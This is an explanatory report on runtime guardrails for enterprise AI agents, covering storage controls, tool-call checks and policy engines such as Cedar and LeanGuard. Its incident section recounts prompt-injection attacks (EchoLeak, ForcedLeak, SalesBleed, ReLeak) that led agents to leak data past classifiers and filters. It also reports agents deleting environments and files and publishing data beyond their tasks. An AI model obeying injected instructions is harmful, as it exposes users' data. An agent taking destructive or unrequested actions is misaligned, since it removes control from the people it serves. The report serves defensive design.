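# Runtime guardrails for AI agents in enterprise software: why protecting stored data is not enough, and how the guardrails are tested

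## What storage protection covers and what an AI agent changes

A runtime guardrail is a software control that checks what an AI agent reads and does while the agent works. It can allow a step, change it, hold it until a person approves, or block it. Companies add guardrails when they connect language models to customer databases, mail systems and payment services, because the models can then send emails, delete records and make payments as well as answer questions.

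Most older protections for company data guard it where it is stored. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to the thief, and access rights keep one department out of another's files. But an AI agent usually has permission to read the data, just as a legitimate user does, and any harm comes from what it does afterwards. Storage protection and runtime control are therefore separate layers, and each can stop things that the other doesn't.

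### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers classify data by what is happening to it. In its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines data at rest as information that is neither in process nor in transit and that sits on a component such as a disk drive or a database (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-28*). The definition depends on the state of the information, regardless of the type of device or how often anyone opens the file.

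Data in transit is moving within a computer system or between systems. Data in use is being processed by an application. TechTarget, a trade publication, treats these two states and data at rest as the complete set. A single record can pass through all three in under a second, moving from the disk, across the network and into a program's memory. When the program is an AI agent, data in use includes the unencrypted text that the language model is processing.

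### What each storage control checks

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back, whatever their purpose. In *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a NIST draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) recommend encrypting sensitive data at rest to protect it against unauthorized access and the loss or theft of storage media. For data in shared storage, they say encryption should also keep out the service provider's own staff. Data is typically encrypted and decrypted at one place in its path, the "point of encryption", with ciphertext on one side and usable text on the other. Any permitted access carries the data across that point. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise that storage encryption "should not be the primary confidentiality protection for sensitive data". Encryption in transit similarly protects data from eavesdroppers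 on the network, but only as far as the end of the connection.

Access control checks an identity against a list of permissions when a request is made. It protects against outsiders and against insiders who lack the particular right. A glossary reprinted by AMU Edge and adapted from a US government standard describes access control mechanisms as measures that both deny unauthorized access and permit authorized access. Chandramouli and Hibbard want the default to be "deny all", with the rights to read, write, modify and delete each granted separately to those who need them, which is the principle of least privilege. The check ends once a permitted read has gone through.

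A classification label marks a file or a database field as, for example, public, internal or confidential. People attach labels when they create a document, or scanning software attaches them later. A label has an effect only when another control checks it, so that control determines when the label applies and to what. Vendors have begun to extend classification to AI systems. Microsoft, for example, applies the sensitive-information types of Purview, its data-governance product, to users' prompts and models' responses. Keeping a label attached while an agent summarises and recombines the data is a harder problem, which a separate family of designs addresses.

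Of the storage controls, data-loss prevention (DLP) comes closest to watching behaviour. DLP programs identify sensitive data by predefined rules and continuously monitor how people use, send and store it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' guidance for staff, *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. A typical rule searches outgoing mail for strings formatted like card numbers. It works against both careless and dishonest employees, at the moment the data moves. Although DLP reaches beyond storage, it belongs with the storage controls because it, too, starts from the sensitivity of the data and has no access to the task for which somebody is moving it. End-to-end encryption of communications also makes DLP tools that inspect network traffic less effective, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note.

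### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) defines an agent by a loop in which software prompts a model, processes the model's output (for instance by selecting and calling a function with the inputs the model specified), and returns the result to the model as part of the next prompt. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers also call that software the harness.

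Runtime control is possible because the model requests actions and the harness carries them out. The model only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function such as a database query, an email or a refund. The harness detects the request, runs the function, and places the result in the model's next input. Other software can inspect the request before the function runs.

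Many tool calls now use a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). In the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client application's identity and capabilities. A sample request published with that version specifies a search tool, the search term and the application that sent the request, but does not include the user's reason for the search (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

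An agent also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in that text to redirect the agent from its user's task. NIST attributes the weakness to the way generative models combine data and instructions in a single channel. Someone who can edit a web page, document or support ticket that the agent reads can therefore give the model instructions without touching the application. In one of NIST's examples, an attacker's text causes a model built into an email client to forward certain emails to an inbox the attacker controls. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and reserves *direct* for attacks by the system's own user; in discussions of agents, "prompt injection" mostly means the indirect kind. In March 2025, NIST judged that no mitigation then available gave full protection, and that designers may do better to assume that injection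 will sometimes succeed.

### A permitted read and a wrong email

Suppose Priya, who works on a company's support desk, asks an AI agent to send a customer, Jana Novak, a summary of her account. The company encrypts its customer database, limits access by role, labels customer records as confidential and runs DLP on outgoing mail. The agent finds the right record and writes a correct summary. It then searches the contact list for "Novak" and takes the first address listed, which belongs to a different customer.

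| Step | Storage control that applied | Why the step went through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the record under Priya's rights | Access rights | Support staff may read customer records |
| The database loads the record and decrypts it | Encryption at rest | The database holds the key and decrypts for every permitted reader |
| The record travels to the harness | Encryption in transit | The harness is the proper end of the connection |
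| The model reads the record | Classification label | "Confidential" data is open to support staff |
| The agent searches the contact list | Access rights | Support staff may search it |
| The agent emails the summary | DLP | The rule lets account summaries go to customers, and the recipient is a customer |

In MCP's format, leaving out the technical fields, the last step would look roughly like this:

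```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
            "arguments": {"to": "contact-20871",
                          "subject": "Your account summary",
                          "body": "Dear Ms Novak, ..."}}}
```

The request is well formed, and Priya has the right to make it. Only the contact number is wrong, and only in light of a record the agent read a few steps earlier. NIST's definition of *data loss* covers the exposure of sensitive information through theft or leakage, so the company has just lost data even though every control worked as configured.

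Some stricter settings could have prevented this. Without the right to search contacts, the agent would have had to use the address on the record. A DLP rule against all account data in outgoing mail would also have stopped the message, but it would block every summary that a customer had requested too. Giving the agent its own identity, separate from Priya's, would make the log clearer but would not change the outcome, as long as that identity could also read records and send mail. The narrow remedy is to compare the recipient with the customer whose record the agent has just opened. That check needs information about both the read and the send at the moment of sending, and none of the controls in the table has both.

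Clerks misaddress emails too, so the example alone does not show that agents need controls which clerks never had. The difference is in how the recipient is chosen. A conventional program takes the address from the field its developer specified, whereas an agent works out how to do the task as it goes, partly from text that outsiders may have written. NIST's request for information notes that companies can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. It also lists the behaviour of *uncompromised* models as a risk, since they may threaten confidentiality with no attacker involved. If an attacker hid a line in the support ticket asking for a copy of the summary to be sent to an outside address, the first four rows of the table would stay the same. DLP might catch that version, since the second recipient is not a customer. The example does not show how often either version happens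 to real companies, which has to come from the incident record.

### Access, action and purpose

The example combines three questions that are easier to handle separately: whether this identity may read the data, whether this action may happen now, and whether the action serves what the user asked for.

*AI Security*, a page from Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, describes an employee who asks an assistant to review a supplier's outstanding invoices and prepare a payment. Data policies control access by determining which invoices the assistant can retrieve. The payment service controls the action by verifying, before any money moves, that the employee has the authority to submit the transaction. Suppose the assistant submits the payment straight away, for a sum well within the employee's authority. The payment would pass both checks even though the employee only asked for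 it to be prepared, because permission tables don't record what the employee asked for.

Storage controls mainly govern access to data, but they also restrict some actions. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend locking sensitive objects against deletion or requiring extra authentication to delete them, and a lock would stop even an agent with otherwise valid rights. Least privilege also helps, since an agent cannot leak a record it cannot open. They write in their draft that storage for AI workloads faces the same types of threat as other storage, at a higher scale and velocity, and that the same controls apply. This conclusion is sound for storage, but what happens to a record after a permitted read is outside the draft's subject.

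Security vendors describe the change in bolder terms. *Rethinking Security for Agentic AI*, a SecurityWeek column by an executive at the security company Cato Networks, calls for a move from static policy enforcement to "real-time behavioral governance". In *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* (2026), Snowflake agrees that agents need controls over their tools and approvals but insists that governance still begins at the data layer. Both texts show what the industry thinks it is building, but neither measures how much harm the new controls prevent.

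### The four points at which a guardrail can intervene

No standards body has yet settled what a runtime guardrail for agents must do. NIST is adapting its control catalogue to AI, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, and the one outline posted there concerns predictive AI. (The project's current title follows a federal order to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The working vocabulary has to come from product documentation.

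The products agree fairly well on where guardrails act. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four intervention points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points exist only for agents, and Microsoft still marks them as previews. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit, lists the same four. Pydantic's guardrails can allow or block, redact part of the text, make the model retry, or hold a tool call for approval. For agents, Microsoft's can only annotate the content and block it.

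Priya's email shows how much depends on where the guardrail checks. A check on the first input finds only a polite request to send a customer her summary. A check on the tool's result can inspect the customer record before it enters the model. This is also the place to look for injected instructions, because the result becomes part of the model's next input. A check on the proposed tool call can inspect the recipient and the text together before anything leaves the company. A check on the final output ("I have sent Ms Novak her summary") happens after the email has been sent. A company that filters only the first input and the last output, as it might for a chatbot, would see two harmless sentences and miss both the customer record and the contents of the email.

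Designers must decide what a guardrail checks for as well as when it checks. Most of the risks in Microsoft's list concern the content of a text, such as violence, copyrighted material or personal data. A preview control called Task Adherence comes closest to addressing purpose. A guardrail can base its decision on fixed written rules or on a second AI model, and the two methods fail in different ways.

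### Miss rate and false-block rate

A guardrail can let a harmful action through or stop an acceptable one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, which statisticians call the false-negative rate. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops, the false-positive rate. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
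|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The guardrail missed 4 of the 20 harmful actions, a miss rate of 20%, and blocked 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 5%. Each rate has its own denominator, which matters because harmful actions are usually rare. The guardrail decided 947 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but one that never blocked anything would have decided 980 correctly. Even with a false-block rate of only 5%, 49 of the guardrail's 65 blocks were mistakes, so the people who handle the blocks will mostly see false alarms.

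Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other. Microsoft's content controls, for example, have a severity threshold, and setting it to flag milder content catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content. Either rate alone therefore gives little information about a guardrail, since one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. The tester must also decide how to count actions held for approval, which are neither blocked nor allowed until a person rules on them.

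Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a job takes 20 acceptable actions and the guardrail has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping each one, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

All these figures depend on someone first classifying the actions as harmful or acceptable. A tester who looked only at the call that sent Jana Novak's summary to the wrong place would have misclassified it.

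## What incidents show about where protection failed

Most of the well-documented failures of AI agents in enterprise software are demonstrations by security researchers, who found a weakness in a product, showed that company data could leak through it, told the vendor, and published after the vendor fixed it. A demonstration proves that a control can fail, but not that anyone lost data. Thefts and accidents inside companies are harder to confirm because the company usually decides how much outsiders learn. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 are based on an account from the vendor, the discoverer or an investigator. Four are demonstrations, one is a theft and two are accidents.

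### Hidden instructions in emails and sales enquiries

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and other company data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose this data, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published it in June as EchoLeak. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

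Access rights worked as designed here. Copilot read only what the employee could read, but a stranger's text influenced what it did with that material. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers object that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The controls that failed were runtime guardrails. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, names two of them: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links from Copilot's output.

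The same team found three more ways to get data out of Copilot and published them on 3 December 2026 as ReLeak. Microsoft's protections against injection had failed again, and on one of the three routes the network isolation around the sandbox where Copilot runs code had also failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched all three between September and November and that the researchers knew of no affected customers. The researchers, who now work for the security vendor Cato Networks, complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their employer has a commercial interest in that complaint, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the weaknesses were real.

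Salesforce went through a similar sequence with Agentforce, its platform for agents that work on customer and sales records. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw with a severity score of 9.4 that could have let attackers steal those records through prompt injection (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Infosecurity Magazine). Salesforce responded by enforcing "Trusted URLs", a list of web addresses to which an agent may send output. Its alert, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), described the list as a defence for use "after a successful prompt injection", so it assumed that some injections would work.

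A year later the exit control, the Trusted URLs check, failed too. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that text submitted through a public sales-enquiry form could lead an Agentforce agent to query customer accounts and send the results past the check. Zenity reported the flaw, which it named SalesBleed, in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Zenity's test asked only for company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts, contacts and other data, far more than it needed to process one new enquiry.

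### A theft with stolen tokens

The one confirmed theft among the seven incidents did not depend on any decision by an AI model. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, connects to customers' Salesforce databases with OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one application use another without a password. Google's threat-intelligence researchers report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that a thief used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce databases. The thief then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure counts possible exposure rather than confirmed losses.

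The protection of the tokens failed. Salesforce's access control accepted them because they were valid, as it should, and Larsen and colleagues do not attribute the theft to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A guardrail inside the agent's harness would have had nothing to inspect, because the thief queried Salesforce directly. Narrower token permissions, shorter token lifetimes or a database limit on bulk exports would have reduced the loss. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse.

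### Accidents without an attacker

In January 2026, a code error caused Copilot's chat to summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although companies had set DLP policies to prevent this. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice admitting the fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

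Microsoft maintained that nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That is plausible, since those folders mostly hold the user's own writing. But the companies had wanted to keep the text out of the model, and the protection failed to do that. The companies also had no way to detect the fault themselves. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that customers learned of it from Microsoft weeks later.

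The cause of the other accident is in dispute. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to view their costs had an outage in one region. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to that report, as relayed in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. It also denied the Financial Times's claim of a second outage.

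Amazon did not mention the reported deletion in its reply. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agent may have caused the damage by using a role with too many rights. Amazon told TechRadar, for *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. Since the outage, Amazon has required peer review for access to production systems. Either a narrower role or a refusal at the approval step could have prevented the outage.

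| Case | Harm shown | Did storage protection work? | What failed | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Demonstration; no known exploitation | Yes | Injection classifier and link filter | A reliable block on data leaving for unapproved addresses |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes | Control over where the agent sends output | An enforced list of trusted addresses |
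| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce, 2026 | Demonstration | Yes, but with wide read rights | Trusted URLs check | A check without the gap; narrower read rights would have limited the loss |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Demonstration; no known victims | Yes | Injection protections and, on one route, network isolation | Blocks on every outbound route, or keeping outside emails away from Copilot |
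| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Data theft; over 700 organisations potentially affected | In Salesforce, yes; for the tokens, no | Protection of the tokens | Better-guarded tokens; narrower rights would have limited the loss |
| Copilot and labelled emails, 2026 | Copilot processed emails that it should have skipped | No: labels and DLP policies had no effect | The code that applied them | A separate label check before text reaches the model |
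| Amazon cost service, 2025 | Outage of one service in one region | No, on Amazon's account | Access rights | A narrower role, or approval by a second person |

The last column is a matter of judgement, since nobody reran the incidents with the missing control in place.

### Whether narrower read rights should come first

The four demonstrations best support the claim that protection should move from storage to runtime. The agent's access rights allowed it to read the data, and the damage came from where the data went next. Some real exposures follow the same pattern. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents posted the screenshots to public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. An agent that tests software may well need to take screenshots, but it does not need to publish them, and a check at the moment of posting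 could catch that.

Security Boulevard's *How Runtime Security Can Turn AI Into an Engine for Innovation* argues that agents need runtime control because they interpret instructions, so no configuration checklist can anticipate everything they will do. It adds that an agent with its owner's full rights can cause damage if a request is merely ambiguous. In its hypothetical example, a manager asks his reporting agent to remove outdated data from a report, and the agent deletes customer records. The example is weaker than the argument, because a reporting agent has no need to delete records, and a read-only account would have prevented the accident without any runtime control.

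In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, argues that access controls should come before guardrails. He says guardrails and injection detection lower the rate of bad outcomes but never bring it to zero. A company can, however, decide which of its documents, systems and credentials an agent can reach, and an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read, even if someone manipulates the model. Access decisions therefore limit how much damage an agent can do, so a company should correct excessive sharing before it connects an assistant to its files.

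Suppose an agent can access 100,000 customer records, and a guardrail misses 5% of attempts to steal them all. The expected loss is 5,000 records per attempt. Limiting the agent to 1,000 records, without a guardrail, reduces the expected loss to at most 1,000, and combining the two measures reduces it to 50. Limiting access helps even more when attacks are repeated. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A company relying only on the guardrail would then probably lose all 100,000 records, while one that limited access would still lose no more than 1,000.

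Companies have also had repeated warnings about excessive sharing. An article excerpted on Slashdot in November 2024 described firms that deployed Copilot and found that it let employees read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel files. The firms' permissions had been lax for years, but ordinary employees had no tool for finding the documents. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reported much the same worry, that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but this is often too much.

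A case in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* shows what narrower rights could have prevented. A coding assistant needed one access token, but the file that held it also contained production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. The assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. Storing the token separately would have kept the rest out of those transmissions. (The account comes from NordLayer, whose monitoring product observed the sessions, and does not name the company.)

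Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, whose researchers found SalesBleed, thinks narrowing access can't succeed and compares it to "Whac-a-Mole", according to comments to Fortune relayed by People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He says companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on friction to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated, and they find data that nobody explicitly granted them. He advises companies to assume agents will find sensitive data, and to focus on detecting this and reacting quickly.

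Bargury is right that no company will clean up every old link and group permission. But reacting fast has a poor record in these cases. The Drift thief had twelve days, the labelled emails went to Copilot for weeks, and the coding assistant repeated its mistake ten times. Detection also comes too late when a single message completes the leak. His objection is a good reason to add runtime control, but it does not justify leaving excessive permissions in place. Each man most strongly recommends the layer his own company sells, but neither recommends relying on it alone. Shashanka's plan includes logs of every tool call and human approval for irreversible actions, while Bargury calls for "defense in depth".

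Narrow read rights have two limits. An agent that answers questions about a customer needs to read that customer's record, as Priya's did, so a wrong or manipulated email can still expose it. Limiting read rights also doesn't prevent deletion, which has to be controlled in storage by narrowing the agent's rights to change or delete data.

On this evidence, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak most strongly support runtime control. In both cases, the product was allowed to read the data, and Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak with a check on outgoing data. The Drift theft and the Amazon outage support storage control, including access rights. A guardrail on the agent would have missed the Drift theft, and Amazon attributes its outage to a role with the wrong permissions.

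SalesBleed and ReLeak show why agents need both runtime controls and limits on what they can read. The vendors had strengthened their runtime controls after earlier reports, but researchers got past them again. Until the vendors fixed the new flaws, only limits on what the agent could read would have contained a real attack. These limits can apply to untrusted text as well as secrets. For example, Microsoft says a DLP policy can withhold emails from outside the company from Copilot. Such a policy would have kept the attackers' emails out of the model in EchoLeak and ReLeak, though it would also stop Copilot from helping with customers' messages.

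The fault with labelled emails also shows the need for both storage and runtime control, but for a different reason. People set a label in storage, but software has to apply it when the agent reads the email. One coding error disabled that step, and nobody outside Microsoft noticed. The label and the DLP policy both depended on the same code, so a company using them with an AI assistant had fewer independent protections than it might have thought. The incidents are a reason to add runtime control, but not to weaken storage control.

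### What case reports leave out

Incident reports don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of agents at work, or of actions they took. A rising count can mislead for the same reason. According to the Security Boulevard article, its author's company saw the number of agents in enterprises grow more than 300-fold in the year to January 2026. If incidents had grown 100-fold in that year, the rate per agent would still have fallen by at least two-thirds.

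Disclosure is also selective. Security companies look for flaws in widely used products because finding one brings attention, and they publish the attacks that worked. This helps explain why all four demonstrations in the table concern products from Microsoft or Salesforce. A firm whose agent deletes the firm's own files has little reason to tell anybody. Amazon published its account only after a newspaper reported the outage.

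Nobody issues an advisory when a classifier catches a malicious email or a policy refuses a deletion. Published cases therefore give only a partial count of the harmful actions that got through, and they don't show how many harmful actions guardrails stopped or how many acceptable ones they blocked by mistake. Neither EchoLeak and ReLeak nor a year with few published cases is enough to infer whether Microsoft's classifier usually works.

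Even the facts of a single case can be uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both explanations for the Amazon outage, whereas CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) states as fact that the agent decided to tear down the environment and omits Amazon's denial. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a coding agent deleted some 48,000 live files, but it relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The people affected may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. CSO Online reports that some agents produce no logs and that coding agents can overwrite the logs of their own sessions.

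## Rules that allow or deny each tool call

A policy engine compares each proposed tool call with fixed written rules before the call runs. Its decision is a function of four inputs:

*decision*(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

For a refund, the tool is the payment service's refund function, and the arguments are the order number and the amount. The state is the set of facts the company holds independently of the model, such as who is logged in, what the order database contains and which calls the agent has already made. The policy is the set of rules, and "ask" means holding the call for approval. The engine doesn't use a language model to decide, so the same four inputs always give the same answer. Injected text can change which call the agent proposes, but not how the engine evaluates it.

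### One refund through the gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a commercial engine of this kind. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works at a gateway, a checkpoint on the network path between an agent and its tools. Suppose Priya's company connects its support agent to a refund tool through such a gateway, and Priya asks the agent to refund a customer $190.

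The harness sends the tool call to the gateway, which holds it while the engine evaluates it. Priya's identity and role come from a signed token that the model cannot alter, as AWS points out in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The model writes the order number and the amount, so these may be wrong or manipulated. If a rule depends on earlier calls, the engine looks those up too. It then allows or denies the call and logs the decision. An allowed call goes on to the refund tool, and the result returns to the model. After a denial, the model receives a refusal and may try something else.

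Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. A rule that lets support staff refund less than $200 looks like this, with the gateway's address shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
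  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The `principal` is the user, the `action` is the tool, and `context.input` holds the arguments. A gateway with a policy engine blocks every call unless at least one `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides all permits. If a company forgets to write a permit, the gateway will wrongly block a call, and somebody will probably notice. The list of tools that the gateway gives the agent also omits any that the policy would always deny. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which helps it decide quickly. Developers report that decisions typically take under a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

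Cedar rules return only allow or deny. AWS accepts human approval for critical operations, but warns that relying on it as the main control reduces autonomy and can tire people into approving too much. Agentao, an open-source runtime from researchers at Chinese police institutions, makes more use of human approval, combining permission modes with requests for the user's confirmation (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026, *AGENTAO*). It runs inside the host application, where it controls local files and shell commands as well as external tools, and it records events so that people can later reconstruct what happened. Jin and colleagues claim only that it makes agents easier to govern and inspect, and they offer no formal guarantee. Running inside the host application suits an assistant that works on somebody's own computer. AWS's gateway lets a security team apply one set of rules to many agents, but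 covers only the calls that pass through it.

### Translating rules into Cedar

The people who know a company's refund rules often can't write Cedar, so AgentCore accepts plain English. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* shows how a sentence allowing a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500 becomes a Cedar rule much like the one above. A language model translates the sentence, and two automated checks follow. The first compares the rule with the descriptions of the available tools and rejects any tool or parameter that doesn't exist. The second, Cedar Analysis, turns the rule into a mathematical formula and tests whether it would allow everything, deny everything or depend on an impossible condition. The findings guide corrections to the rule. When the company attaches its rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis also checks the whole set for conflicts.

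AWS's examples show how easily a reader could miss such errors. One refund rule can never allow a refund because it requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the writer meant "or". A discount rule applies to every order because it covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. Another rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but it has no effect because a separate rule forbids their refunds below $500.

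Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit makes the policy more permissive, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. A limited-edition order of 73 items, for example, now gets the discount.

These checks cannot show that a rule matches what the company meant. If the model turned "less than $200" into `amount < 2000`, the rule would pass both checks because it refers to a real tool, allows some refunds and denies others. Someone who knows the intended rule has to read the translation or try it on sample refunds of $199, $200 and $201. Careful wording reduces the risk, and AWS advises against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against "A or B and C" without brackets.

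### A daily limit on refunds

Suppose the company adds a second limit, under which refunds may total at most $500 a day. The agent then makes three refunds of $190:

| Refund | Amount | Under $200? | Day's total with this refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 | Yes | $190 | Allow |
| 2 | $190 | Yes | $380 | Allow |
| 3 | $190 | Yes | $570 | Deny |

A standard Cedar rule can't enforce the daily limit, because it evaluates one request at a time and each of these requests is acceptable alone. To enforce the limit, the engine needs a record of past calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls and their results. AgentCore supports Dogwood. A Dogwood rule for the daily limit would add up the amounts of all refund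 requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one, and deny the current request if the total exceeded $500. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a request event for each authorised request. The denied refund should therefore not count towards the total, and a later refund of $120 would bring it to exactly $500 and go through.

The rule has to count requested refunds rather than completed ones. InfoQ relays AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Counting requests has a smaller drawback, which is that a refund the payment service rejects still uses up part of the limit.

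Even the correct version would not enforce a daily limit for the whole company. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the calling software supplies the session's ID, so a new session starts from zero. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns of this. If the company opened a session for each customer conversation, the agent could refund up to $500 in each one. Adding or changing a history rule also invalidates open sessions, so an edit at noon would reset the count. The 24-hour window, the longest AgentCore allows, covers the previous 24 hours rather than resetting at midnight. A company that needs a firm daily limit should keep the running total in the payment system, which handles every refund.

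Dogwood's rules are also harder to verify because they can depend on past calls. Cedar's automated analysis can't check such conditions, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS built a separate language. A company that adds the daily limit loses some of the checking that would catch a contradictory rule.

A history rule can make the comparison that would have caught Priya's misaddressed email. An AWS article republished as HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Each call passes when checked on its own. AWS's rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. A rule for Priya's email would have to take the permitted recipient from the customer record, not from the contact search that returned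 the wrong Novak. The rule would still fail if the agent had opened both Novaks' records in the same session.

### LeanGuard

LeanGuard, a research system, combines rules about past actions with a mathematical proof. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. A rule can refer to the past with three operators:

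- PREVIOUS: a condition held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier time.
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since some event.

Each operator can apply within a time window and to one customer, conversation or resource. A rule can therefore require the agent to have read *this* order before changing it. LeanGuard allows a call under these conditions:

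allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurs)

A requirement is an added obligation, for example that the customer must have confirmed the exchange. The last condition makes LeanGuard deny a call when an error occurs. Suppose a rule blocks refunds on accounts flagged for fraud, and one account has no fraud field. A carelessly written program might treat the missing field as false and issue the refund, but LeanGuard denies the call.

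LeanGuard takes facts from the company's database and its own log, so the model's text alone cannot satisfy a rule that requires the customer's agreement. Each confirmation is valid once, and only for the exact action the customer saw. LeanGuard also records a budget reservation before the tool runs, which stops simultaneous calls from using the same budget twice.

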